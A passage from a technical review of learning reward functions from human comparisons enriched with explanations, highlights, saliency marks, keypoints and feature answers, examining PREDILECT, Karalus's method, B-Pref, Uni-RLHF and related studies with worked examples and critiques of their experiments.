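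where $\mathbb E$ is an average over the positive highlights $h^+$ or the negative ones $h^-$, and $j$ is the last step of a highlight. The sum runs backwards from that step, and the discount $\lambda$, a number below 1, makes earlier steps count for less.

The signs are the wrong way round. Training minimises the loss, so with positive weights the printed $L_+$ lowers the predicted reward of the stretches people liked, and the printed $L_-$ raises the reward of those they disliked. The accompanying text describes the aim correctly, as maximising positive highlights and minimising negative ones. The intended form has the minus sign on the other term:

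$$L_+=-\,\mathbb E_{h^+}\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lambda^l\,\hat r(s_{j-l},a_{j-l})\Big],\qquad L_-=\mathbb E_{h^-}\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lambda^l\,\hat r(s_{j-l},a_{j-l})\Big]$$

Negative weights would also fix the problem, but Holk and colleagues give no values for the weights, $\lambda$ or $L$. The problem is most likely a printing error, since a system trained on reversed highlights would probably not have beaten plain comparisons.

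To see what difference the signs make, take the invented clip with only its speed highlight, on steps 5 to 7. Suppose every score starts at 0, so $P$, the predicted probability of the person's choice, is 0.5. Let $\alpha_+=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, and let training move each score freely by a tenth of its push.

| | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Each other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the comparison | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
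| Push from the highlight | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| New score, intended signs | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| New score, printed signs | −0.031 | −0.040 | −0.050 | 0.050 |

With the intended signs, the marked steps gain almost three times as much as the others, but with the printed signs they end up below every other step in the clip. The discount also gives step 7 more weight than step 6, though the robot was slowest at step 6. The search is for an extreme value, which can lie anywhere in the stretch, whereas weighting the end most would suit a highlight that leads up to an event.

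After this update (with the intended signs), the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.78, and the push from the comparison falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The push from the highlight doesn't fall, because $L_+$ is a plain sum of scores with no optimum. This could help a good deal with credit assignment, because the scores of the marked steps continue to rise after the model has learned to predict the choice.

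It also gives the highlights a lot of influence. The push from one comparison is $1-P$, which is always below 1, so at a weight of 1 the last step of a highlight outweighs any single comparison. Only the network's last layer, a tanh function that keeps every score between −1 and 1, stops the rise. Marked stretches therefore drift towards the same extreme scores, whether the robot passed very slowly or only a little below its usual speed. Unlike the marks in POLITE, these highlights act on the predicted reward itself, so a misplaced one directly distorts that reward.

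Highlights also affect the overall level of the reward, which comparisons of equally long clips leave open. With the intended signs, raising every score by a constant $c$ changes the highlight terms by

$$(\alpha_--\alpha_+)\,c\sum_{l=0}^{L}\lambda^l$$

If $\alpha_+$ is larger than $\alpha_-$, training can reduce the loss by raising all the scores together. It can also do this when the weights are equal if a batch of queries contains only positive highlights, which is quite likely when people are asked why they preferred a clip. If the scores become positive, the agent may delay reaching the goal, as in the maze that Knox and colleagues describe.

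### Half the queries in two simulated tasks

Holk and colleagues first tested PREDILECT on two tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of simulated environments. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. In Cheetah, a flat, two-legged robot runs forward. A simulated teacher chose the clip with the higher true reward 90% of the time.

The simulated teacher also gave reasons, using a fixed rule. It monitored the robot's forward speed in Cheetah and the distance from fingertip to target in Reacher, and it named that feature for highlighting whenever the value crossed a set threshold within a clip. This rule replaced both the typed sentence and GPT-4's interpretation of it, so the simulations test the objective and the search but not the step that turns written reasons into highlights.

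In both tasks, PREDILECT learned faster with 200 queries than the baseline, which learned from comparisons only, did with 400. Each method received a tenth of its queries at a time, and its agent practiced for 20,000 steps between batches.

This is evidence that PREDILECT saved at least half the queries in these two tasks. It doesn't show how large the saving was, because the curves include neither the baseline with 200 queries nor PREDILECT with 400. Plain comparisons might have done nearly as well with 200 queries as with 400, or they might have needed thousands to match PREDILECT.

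An additional experiment in Cheetah removed the comparison loss and trained on the highlight terms alone:

| Training signal | Queries | Final total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and highlights | 200 | 2,378 |
| Highlights alone | 200 | 635 |
| Highlights alone | 400 | 968 |

Holk and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement comes from combining the two kinds of feedback. But the table has no row for comparisons alone, so it measures only the effect of adding comparisons to highlights. The effect of adding highlights can be seen only in the learning curves, where the number of queries also differs.

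### What the simulated highlights give away

A more serious objection is that, in both tasks, the one feature the teacher monitored and could give as a reason was the main term of the true reward, which the experimenters used to judge success. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, from the current version of the same library, gives the true reward at each step as the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared joint torques. Gymnasium's *Reacher* page gives it as minus the distance from fingertip to target, with a similar penalty for torque.

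In Cheetah, we can calculate how much of the reward this one term accounts for. An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so a total reward of 2,378 is about 2.4 per step. The robot has six joints with torques between −1 and 1, so the torque penalty can't exceed 0.6 per step. Forward speed therefore contributed between 2.4 and 3.0 per step, and the penalty subtracted at most a fifth of that.

The reward model's input already included the speed, as one of 17 numbers describing the robot's state, along with 6 numbers describing its action. A learner given only comparisons has to infer from them which of these 23 numbers matter. PREDILECT's learner also received highlights on the fastest or slowest stretches, which made speed stand out. A person watching the cheetah would be less consistent. They might like a clip because the gait looked smooth or the robot didn't stumble, and neither reason identifies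 the steps with the highest reward.

The ablation partly answers this objection. If the highlights had revealed the true reward, an agent that learned from them alone should have run well, but it reached only about a quarter of the combined system's total. This may be because the highlight terms push the fastest stretch of every preferred clip towards the same top score, even in a clip where the robot hardly moves. The agent can learn from them that speed is good, but it needs comparisons between clips to learn how much better a fast run is than a slow one. The simulated highlights thus held nearly all the information about the reward, but the training objective extracted only part of it.

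A fairer test would have the teacher highlight a feature that people might mention but that is only loosely related to the reward, such as the angle of the cheetah's body. Another would give the baseline the same hint, for instance by giving its reward model only the forward speed and the torques. If plain comparisons then matched PREDILECT with 200 queries, the benefit would have come from knowing the right feature, not from marking particular steps.

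With a simulated teacher, a richer kind of feedback can perform better simply because it reveals more of the true reward, and this problem is not specific to PREDILECT. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 items of each kind. Descriptive feedback and a version that compares two descriptions generally gave the best results. To produce descriptive feedback, a program grouped similar state-action pairs and scored each group with its average true reward. One such item gives the reward of a typical step directly, while a comparison of two 50-step clips gives one bit about 100 steps.

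### Forty people and a robot in a corridor

Holk and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people gave their reasons in their own words. In a simulated corridor, Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, moved between three humans to reach a star. A formula called the social force model pushed the robot away from people, and one of the robot's actions was to strengthen or weaken this force.

The researchers recruited 43 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed an attention check. That left 20 in the PREDILECT group and 20 in the baseline group. Each person judged 20 pairs of videos, imagining themselves as the humans in the corridor and considering both their comfort and how well the robot reached its goal. Both groups saw pairs from the same initial set, generated by a single pre-trained policy. After each choice, people in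 the PREDILECT group could also type an explanation, and the preferred video stayed on the screen for them to rewatch.

Across both groups, people chose "none" 13.75% of the time. When people in the PREDILECT group had a preference, they explained it 61.44% of the time, a respectable rate for an optional question that paid workers had no financial reason to answer. If that group chose "none" at the overall rate, its members wrote about 210 explanations, between ten and eleven each.

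Holk and colleagues trained a reward model on each group's 400 answers in a single batch, then had a robot practise for 500,000 steps. PREDILECT's reward curve settled just above 0.8 and the baseline's at about 0.6. They regard this as further evidence that PREDILECT learns more efficiently.

The difference is hard to interpret because PREDILECT doesn't define the reward on the vertical axis. Reacher and Cheetah come with a true reward, but the researchers made the corridor task themselves and don't give a reward formula for it. If the curves show the learned reward, then a different reward model scored each robot, and the two scores aren't directly comparable. PREDILECT's model would also give higher scores, since positive highlights push scores up directly and can raise all of them. A robot could then earn 0.8 under one model and 0.6 under the other while behaving in exactly the same way.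 The result would mean much more if the researchers measured something independent, such as how often the robot reached the star without coming too close to anyone.

The paper also doesn't report the number of training runs, and results in reinforcement learning vary a good deal with the random starting point. The combined answers of the 20 people in each group trained a single reward model, so the study may compare only one robot from each method, however many people took part. A simple remedy would have been to show new participants videos of both finished robots, without saying which was which, and ask which they preferred.

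The experimenters also trained a PREDILECT robot using only the highlights about safety, such as distance to humans, and could observe the effect directly in its behaviour. The robot kept its social force, which repels it from people, high throughout training, while the baseline robot gradually lowered its own, perhaps to reach the star faster. Explanations sorted by topic can evidently steer a policy towards one concern. But the experimenters decided which topics to keep, and a stronger repelling force doesn't guarantee that people in the corridor feel more comfortable.

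### How well GPT-4 read the explanations

To check GPT-4, Holk and colleagues compared its labels with those of a human labeller:

| | Feature | Sentiment | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.71% | 77.14% | 80% |
| False positives | 11.54% | 13.04% | 8% |

Missing a feature is fairly harmless, because the program then learns from the choice alone. Inventing one is worse, because the program then marks a stretch of the clip for no reason. Of the features GPT-4 identified, 11.54% were ones the person had not mentioned. When GPT-4 and the labeller agreed on the feature, their labels differed on sentiment in 13% of cases and on magnitude in 8%. Either error reverses the person's wish. If GPT-4 labels praise for low speed as "negative, low", the program punishes the slowest stretch, and if it labels it as "positive, high", the program rewards the fastest. If both labels are wrong, the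 errors cancel out, because "negative, high" also favours a slow robot.

These percentages probably come from a small sample. The three accuracies match 30, 27 and 28 correct answers out of 35, and the false positives match 3 out of 26, 3 out of 23 and 2 out of 25, though multiples of these numbers would fit too. With 35 items, a 95% confidence interval for the first accuracy runs from about 71% to 94%.

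Holk and colleagues note that most of the errors still agreed with the robot's overall goal, which the prompt described. If they count those readings as correct, the error rate drops to a few per cent. This may be reassuring about the robot's performance, but it means that GPT-4 sometimes reported the designers' aims instead of the person's reasons, which defeats the purpose when the two differ. The most common mistakes concerned speed, where the goal of reaching the star favours a fast robot but a slow one is more comfortable for the people around it. Current language models would probably misread fewer sentences, but a better model can't fix a prompt that mixes the designers' aims with the person's reasons.

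### Features chosen beforehand

PREDILECT also depends on a predefined list of features, as noted by Hwang and colleagues, who work with written reasons too. A better language model wouldn't lengthen that list. Participants could write whatever they liked, but only remarks about distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed could lead to a highlight. The program couldn't turn a complaint that the robot turned abruptly or blocked the way into a highlight.

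Because the list is so short, the sentences can't contain much information either. For each of the three features, a person can want a high value, want a low value or not mention it, which allows 27 different wishes, or less than five bits. Someone who wants a slow robot that keeps its distance will probably want the same in later clips. The designers could have learned nearly as much by asking each person three questions at the start, then built the answers into the reward by hand, since they already had formulas for all three features.

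An advantage of highlights over such a questionnaire is that they also record the situation in which the robot behaved a certain way. A highlight on steps 5 to 7 of the invented clip marks slow driving less than two metres from a person, and a reward model also trained on highlights of fast driving in an empty stretch of corridor could learn to slow down only near people. That may be what participants wanted, since one praised a clip for the robot's high speed and others praised slowness. A questionnaire that asks whether the robot should be fast or slow would not capture this preference. The experiments don't show whether the reward model learned such a distinction.

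Holk and colleagues credit PREDILECT's better performance to a reduction in causal confusion. None of their experiments tests this with a planted misleading feature, whereas Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of the large and small objects after training. A list of well-chosen features should protect against some misleading ones, because a feature that isn't on the list can't be highlighted. That protection would come mostly from the designers, who chose the relevant features before anyone watched a clip.

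### Half the queries, and how many minutes

The claim that PREDILECT needs half as many queries rests on the simulations, since both groups in the human study gave 400 preferences. The human study also doesn't show whether explanations save time, because Holk and colleagues don't give separate times for the two groups. Participants took about 25 minutes, including the tutorial and a final survey. At that rate, each group spent more than eight hours giving its 400 answers. If the choices themselves were nearly as quick as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, most of that time went on other things.

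Even if explanations halve the number of queries, they save time only if, like marks, they add less time to the average query than the choice itself takes. The sentence about the slower robot has 13 words, which take about 20 seconds to type at 40 words per minute. If people explain 61% of their choices, that adds 12 seconds to the average query. When a plain choice takes 4 seconds, 200 queries with explanations take 53 minutes and 400 without them take 27. Explanations save time only when a plain choice takes more than 12 seconds.

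Such times are realistic with longer videos. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) measured the time per query with ten people and a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. People either compared two trajectories or watched one and typed how it should change. Written feedback took 11.3% less time per query, including typing. Nine of the ten participants found it time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found written feedback convenient.

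PREDILECT doesn't offer this saving, because people type as well as watching both clips. The timings allow a rough estimate of how long the typing takes. If watching takes the same time per trajectory in both conditions, typing took at least three quarters as long as watching one trajectory, but less time than a whole comparison. A query with two clips, a choice and a sentence would then take 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as one without the sentence. Half as many of these longer queries would take 69% to 94% of the original time, so on long videos explanations could save people some time, though much less than half.

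## Time steps marked as decisive: training on human explanations

PREDILECT has to infer from a sentence which steps a person meant, but the person could mark them directly. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) proposes that a teacher choose between two clips and then mark the steps in both that decided the choice.

The teacher marks which steps mattered, but not whether they were good or bad. This leaves the teacher with one less judgement to make and avoids wrong sentiment labels, which GPT-4 sometimes produced. But the program can't raise the reward of every marked step, because a marked step may be the reason the teacher preferred the other clip. Karalus instead trains the reward model to be more sensitive to its inputs at marked steps than at others.

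People mark whole time steps. Karalus considered letting them mark individual numbers in the robot's state, but few people can interpret raw sensor readings, and choosing among so many options would add to their mental load.

### Matching the slope of the reward to the marks

Saliency methods estimate how much each input matters to a neural network, usually from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that input changes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalised a classifier during training for large gradients at inputs that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. On a toy task with tiny coloured images, where only certain pixels mattered, the classifier reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when it was trained on labels alone. But when the penalty covered only the corner pixels, which forced the classifier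 to use a harder rule, it lowered accuracy until there were enough examples.

Karalus applies the same idea to the steps of a clip. Let $x_t$ be the list of numbers describing the state and action at step $t$, and $x_{t,i}$ one of those numbers. The saliency of the step is

$$\xi_t=\sum_i\left|\frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16}\frac{\partial \hat r(x_t+\epsilon_n)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\right|$$

The program adds a little random noise $\epsilon_n$ to each of 16 copies of the input, averages their gradients, and sums the absolute values over all inputs. The averaging comes from *SmoothGrad* (2017), which uses it to get cleaner saliency maps of images.

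Next, the program compares the saliencies with the teacher's marks, where $e_t$ is 1 for a marked step and 0 for any other. It turns each saliency into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(\xi)=1/(1+e^{-\xi})$ and applies a cross-entropy loss. Karalus's printed formula has a misplaced bracket, but the text calls it the standard loss, which for one clip is

$$L_{\text{marks}}=-\sum_t\big[e_t\log\sigma(\xi_t)+(1-e_t)\log(1-\sigma(\xi_t))\big]$$

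A third term is an L1 penalty, $L_{\text{sparse}}=\sum_t\xi_t$, which keeps the total saliency small because people usually name only a few reasons. With the weights from the workshop version, *Tell my why*, the whole objective is

$$L=L_{\text{choices}}+0.25\,L_{\text{marks}}+0.1\,L_{\text{sparse}}$$

where the program averages the last two terms over all clips. Karalus also replaces the marks 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values, so that a wrong mark does less damage.

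### A five-step example

Suppose the reward model takes only a robot's forward speed $v$ as input and predicts $\hat r=\tanh(wv+b)$, currently with $w=1$ and $b=0$. The teacher marks step 4, where the robot makes a long leap. The other clip has the same speeds and the same mark, so the updates from the comparison cancel and only the effect of the marks remains. The example leaves out the noise and the softening of the marks.

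| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (m/s) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Teacher's mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted reward | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.664 | 0.964 | 0.462 |
| Saliency $\xi$ (slope of the reward) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| $\sigma(\xi)$ | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Push on the slope from the marks | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.17 |
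| Push from the L1 penalty | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Net push on the slope | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.27 |
| Predicted reward after one update | 0.152 | 0.329 | 0.670 | 0.960 | 0.485 |

The comparison contributes 0.69 to the loss, the marks 1.35 and the penalty 0.33. The update moves $w$ and $b$ by a tenth of their gradients.

In practice, the two extra terms mostly flatten the reward at unmarked steps. A saliency can't be negative, so $\sigma(\xi)$ never falls below 0.5, even for a step where the reward is flat. The marks therefore push the slope of an unmarked step down by at least 0.125. They push the slope of a marked step up by at most 0.125, and this push shrinks as the slope grows. The penalty subtracts 0.1 from the upward push, so a marked step stops gaining at a slope of about 0.4. If the weight on the penalty were above 0.125, training would flatten the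 reward at marked steps too.

### A steep reward is not a high reward

The bottom row of the table is more worrying. After the update, the predicted reward has gone down at the marked step and up at all the others, although the leap may be exactly what the teacher liked. The tanh curve is nearly flat at high speeds, and the direct way to make it steeper there is to move the prediction back towards the middle. A larger network has other ways to do this, and in a real comparison the choice would usually resist the change. But the marks alone give no reason to expect a higher reward for a good step. (The reward models that Lee and colleagues tested for B-Pref, a benchmark described below, also end in a tanh.)

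Ross and colleagues had seen this difficulty. They shrank only the gradients of irrelevant inputs. They decided against enlarging the gradients of relevant inputs because those should often be small when a classifier is confident, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Shrinking also has a loophole. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for fast movement and 0 for slow movement, and the reward rises only at medium speeds, which never occur in the clips. Its slope is then zero at every step, so every unmarked step satisfies the loss even though the model still rewards speed. The noisy copies don't help much, because the noise is only 0.01.

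The method also can't work with a linear reward model, such as the earlier one with weights for "fast" and "grasp". The gradient of such a model is the same at every step, so it can't be large at the grasp and small elsewhere. With one mark among 50 steps, the extra terms would just shrink both weights. A neural network can learn a reward that responds to the hand's position only near the cup, which is presumably the kind of solution Karalus hopes for.

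Results from image classification suggest that the problem is real. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained classifiers on small sets of images with the important area highlighted. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues rarely beat labels alone. In one test, classifiers learned from 100 drawings of foxes and cats and then had to tell triangles from circles, the shapes of the two animals' heads. Labels alone gave 62% accuracy, the gradient penalty 61%, and Tao and Shokri's method 81%. They say that saliency maps poorly reflect what a network uses, and that the gradients of the two losses can point in opposite directions and cancel. Their method alternates between the two objectives and trains the network's internal features to resemble those it computes from the highlighted area alone.

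In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner, to pictures of clothing. Losses that constrain saliency moved up to 14 percentage points more of the saliency onto the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the cues no longer matched the labels. Training on pictures showing only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. In medical imaging, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) also reports sharper saliency maps but at best comparable accuracy.

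Predicting the choice from the marked steps alone would be the equivalent, for clips, of removing the background. If the teacher marked the grasp in one clip and a single slow step in the other, the weights on "fast" and "grasp" would grow equally, instead of in a ratio of fifty to one. That comparison wouldn't train the model on the unmarked steps, so this method would probably work best alongside the ordinary loss. Karalus didn't test it, but it seems a more promising use of the same marks.

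### Three simulated robots

Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots: Walker (two legs), Hopper (one leg) and HalfCheetah, the flat runner from the PREDILECT experiments. The baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 system that improves on the method of Christiano and colleagues. Its agent first explores without any reward, so that the first clips show varied behaviour, and the program recalculates the reward of all past experience whenever the reward model changes. Karalus added the two terms for marks to PEBBLE and changed nothing else.

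Both methods received 700 comparisons of clips up to 50 steps long. Each condition had ten runs of 2 million training steps, and Karalus measured the true reward over five new episodes every 10,000 steps. The comparison was fair to the baseline because Karalus briefly tuned the shared settings on PEBBLE and based the weights for the new terms loosely on earlier work.

With a simulated teacher that always chose correctly, the method with marks had a higher mean reward on all three robots. The confidence intervals were clearly separate only on Hopper and overlapped on Walker and HalfCheetah. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, especially since both methods started from the same random seeds. Comparing the runs seed by seed might have given a firmer answer. Both methods eventually reached the same reward on every robot, so the benefit of marks was faster learning.

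Learning speed is measured here in simulator steps, while the teacher's work consists of making comparisons and marks. The workshop version lists 70 comparisons every 20,000 steps, so the teacher made all 700 within roughly the first tenth of training. Any lead the agent gained after that saved computing time but not the teacher's time. Because both methods used 700 comparisons, the experiment doesn't show how many comparisons the marks could replace. Running the method with 350 comparisons against PEBBLE with 700 would have tested this.

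Karalus concedes that marking takes more mental effort than choosing, but argues that faster learning reduces total human interaction. The experiment doesn't support this argument, for the reasons above. With the times assumed in the earlier illustration, marking would triple the time for 700 comparisons, to 140 minutes. Karalus also says that the trade-off depends on the task, the interface and the people, and that a richer interface may frustrate teachers less than only choosing. Both claims are plausible, but only a study with people could test them.

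### Teachers who make mistakes

Real people don't always choose the clip with the higher reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore designed a benchmark with a perfect simulated teacher, the Oracle, and five imperfect ones, each with a single fault:

| Teacher | How it differs from the Oracle |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so close calls often go wrong |
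| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Counts each step 10% less than the one after it |

For Equal, *RIME* (2024) sets the threshold for "close" at a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. Myopic's fault is severe in a 50-step clip because the last seven steps carry just over half the total weight.

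Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned efficiently from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong answers. On a four-legged walking task, PEBBLE did better with ties and skipped questions than with perfect answers.

Karalus ran both methods with all the B-Pref teachers and compared the methods' optimality gaps. The optimality gap is how far the normalised score falls short of the ideal, so a method that learns quickly has a small gap. In what Karalus calls "quite a few cases", the method with marks had a smaller gap and the confidence intervals did not overlap. In the other cases, the marks did no harm. Karalus reports the gaps only in a chart, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

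Unsigned marks have an advantage when the teacher picks the wrong clip, because a mark that a step was decisive remains correct. In PREDILECT, a positive highlight would reward part of the worse clip. But the B-Pref faults apply only to choices, and Karalus describes no matching faults in the marks. A person who remembers only the end of a clip would base the choice on the end and also mark the end. In the simulation, the marks accompanying a faulty choice came from a separate source that hadn't made the error, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

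### Marks from a trained policy

That separate source was a policy that had already learned the task. Karalus applied Integrated Gradients to this policy and used the results as the teacher's marks. Integrated Gradients is a saliency method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. The paper doesn't describe how Karalus converted the graded values into yes-or-no marks.

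Such an attribution reflects what drives the policy's choice of action, which may have little to do with why a viewer prefers a clip. For example, a hopping robot might have to adjust its foot so precisely just before landing that a small change in a joint angle would require a quite different action. The attribution could be large at that moment even if the robot lands smoothly and a viewer notices nothing. A viewer would be more likely to mark a visible stumble.

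In many clips of running or hopping, a viewer might have nothing to mark. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) told people comparing Hopper clips to prefer steady jumping to an unstable landing or near fall, and to judge by distance if both robots jumped well. A near fall happens at particular steps, but distance builds up over the whole clip, so someone who prefers a clip for its distance could reasonably mark every step or none.

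The simulation may also favour the method because the marks and the reward model's saliencies both come from gradients, while human marks do not. Dembinsky and colleagues found that training on one kind of gradient map carried over best to other gradient-based maps, and less well to maps made by covering parts of the picture. PREDILECT's simulated highlights revealed the true reward, whereas these marks come from a finished solution to the task, which nobody would have when teaching a robot something new.

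Karalus calls the simulated teacher a weakness but argues that it allowed ten runs per condition and many conditions, whereas a study with a few participants couldn't have shown the gains with confidence. This is a good argument for testing the loss in simulation first, but it doesn't show that the loss would work with marks from people, and results for plain choices suggest caution. Yuan and colleagues compared choices from about 100 paid workers with choices from a scripted teacher. Averaged over nine datasets of walking, hopping and running, one learning algorithm with a simple reward network scored 74.8 with scripted choices and 51.9 with human ones. With a more complex reward network, the same algorithm scored 63.3 with scripted choices and 71.8 with human ones. If simulation can't predict the effect of real choices, it probably can't predict the effect of real marks, because people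 can differ much more in their marks than in their choices.

### Key frames marked by people in a maze

Yuan and colleagues did collect marks from people, using Uni-RLHF, their platform for gathering several kinds of feedback. One kind is the keypoint, a frame that a person marks as important. In their illustration, an agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach its goal, and those two moments are the keypoints. In the experiment, paid workers watched clips of an agent moving through a maze and marked important movements and turns. They could skip a clip that didn't help with the task.

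The marks are used to train a program that predicts, from any state $s_t$, the closest marked state, by minimizing the distance between the two. (The printed loss has a stray minus sign, which would maximize the distance.) The policy receives this prediction as an extra input and can treat it as a subgoal. The marks don't affect the reward, so there is no need to turn an unsigned mark into one, and the agent learns where the important places are without having to work out how good they are. But the closest marked state may be behind the agent. Just after a turn, the prediction would still be the corner the agent has left, and the policy has to learn when to ignore it.

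The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories with a reward that is almost always zero. Yuan and colleagues trained each version three times and report normalised scores, on which 100 is the level of an expert:

| Maze | Without keypoints | With keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 131.7 ± 33.3 |
| Large | 97.1 ± 25.4 | 150.6 ± 60.2 |

The gains are large, though the one for the large maze is uncertain because there were only three runs and they varied so much. The results show that people's marks can help an agent that already has a reward from the environment. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether marks do better than choices between clips. They compared the agent only with the same agent without keypoints, and left comparisons between kinds of feedback to future work. They also don't report how many maze clips there were or how long people spent on them.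 A maze is also an easy case for marking, since turns are easy to see and an agent in the same maze will reach the same corners again.

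## Features, image regions and reasons marked instead of moments

A person might prefer that a robot pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. Marking the moment of lifting can't show whether size or colour decided the choice, but the person could say which in one word. Several systems therefore ask people which feature, part of the image or reason led to their judgement.

### Which feature decided the comparison

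In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) taught a simulated car a passenger's preferred driving style. The passenger watches two trajectories, picks the better one, and names the feature most responsible for the preference. The reward is a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars and alignment with the road.

Let $\theta_i$ be the weight of feature $i$, and $\Delta_i$ the difference between its totals over trajectories $A$ and $B$. The program holds a probability $b(\theta)$ for every candidate set of weights. After a choice $c$ and a named feature $f$, it updates them by

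$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,P(c\mid\theta)\,P(f\mid\theta)$$

$$P(c=A\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_c\sum_i\theta_i\Delta_i}},\qquad P(f\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta_f|\theta_f\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_f|\theta_i\Delta_i|}}$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_f$ express how reliably people answer each question. The choice follows the Bradley–Terry model. The feature answer follows the assumption that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward. (The paper's main formula leaves $\theta_f$ outside the absolute value, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. The version that Basu and colleagues fitted to people's answers has it inside.)

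Suppose the program starts with even odds on two candidate rewards for the boxes, one in which only size matters and one in which only redness does. Each candidate gives its feature a weight of 1, and the boxes differ by 1 on both features. The choice of the large red box is equally likely under both candidates, so the odds stay even no matter how many choices between large red and small blue boxes the person makes. With $\beta_f=2.5$, the value in the simulations, the answer "size" has a probability of 0.92 under the first candidate and 0.08 under the second, so one such answer moves the odds to 12 to 1 in favor of the first.

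In simulations with 20 different true rewards and up to 40 queries, feature questions led to significantly more accurate rewards than comparisons alone, and to better driving in new situations. This held whether answers were perfect or had realistic errors. Basu and colleagues report significance tests and learning curves, but not the number of queries saved.

In a pilot study, people's choices fitted a $\beta_c$ of 1.6 when they only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named features. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, these values predict correct choices 69% and 94% of the time. Naming features may have made people think harder, and most users believed it had improved their choices. But the program also selected different pairs for the two methods. To make the feature answer useful, it favoured trajectories that differed in only a few features, which are easier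 to compare. A program could show people the same pairs without asking about features, but the study doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries of each kind. They then compared the two learned driving styles in ten new situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. So for an equal number of queries, the extra question produced a clearly better reward. Basu and colleagues don't report how long the extra question took to answer.

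Participants could skip the feature question, because simulated users who skipped it when no feature stood out had taught the program more. Oddly, the program learned much less when it also accounted for likely skips when choosing its queries.

### Learning from the features nobody mentions

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, get more information from such answers by assuming that a feature the person doesn't mention didn't affect the choice. If the person says "size", the program swaps the colours of the two boxes and adds an invented comparison, in which the person prefers a large blue box to a small red one. The real comparison raises the weights on size and redness equally, while the invented one raises the weight on size and lowers the weight on redness, so the two effects on redness cancel.

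If a person mentions one of six features, the program can swap the other five in any combination, which turns one answer into as many as 32 comparisons with no extra work for the person. But if they forgot to mention a second feature that mattered, the invented comparisons will teach the program to ignore it.

Peng and colleagues tested this on imaginary mushrooms with six features, including colour, smell and weight. They trained reward models on the same number of mushroom pairs but varied the type of label. Models trained only on choices between mushrooms did worst. Adding either a preference on every feature or a description of the important features improved the results, and adding both worked best. The gap was widest when only one of the six features mattered.

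They also recorded time and effort, with 36 people in three groups of 12, each answering 30 queries. The group that compared the mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than the group that only chose, but the group that did all this and also described the important features did not. Since that group had more to do, the most likely explanation is chance differences between small groups, so the result is weak evidence that descriptions take no extra time. The participants had also been given the reward function in advance and had practised calculating scores with it, so they knew exactly which features to mention.

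This experiment shows that feature answers help a program learn which features matter. Mushrooms have no time steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether feature answers also help with credit assignment, that is, finding the steps in a clip that explain a preference.

### EXPAND: blurring what doesn't matter

Features are hard to list when an agent sees only pixels. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let people draw boxes around the relevant parts of the image instead. In their system, EXPAND, the person also labels single actions good or bad, and the agent receives the game's own reward as well. EXPAND doesn't use comparisons or a reward model.

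The agent learns $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ on screen $s$. If the person calls an action good, the loss is the amount by which its estimate falls short of the best one:

$$L_{\text{good}}=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)$$

If the person calls an action bad and the agent currently ranks it first, the loss lowers the action's estimate until it is a fixed margin below that of the next best action.

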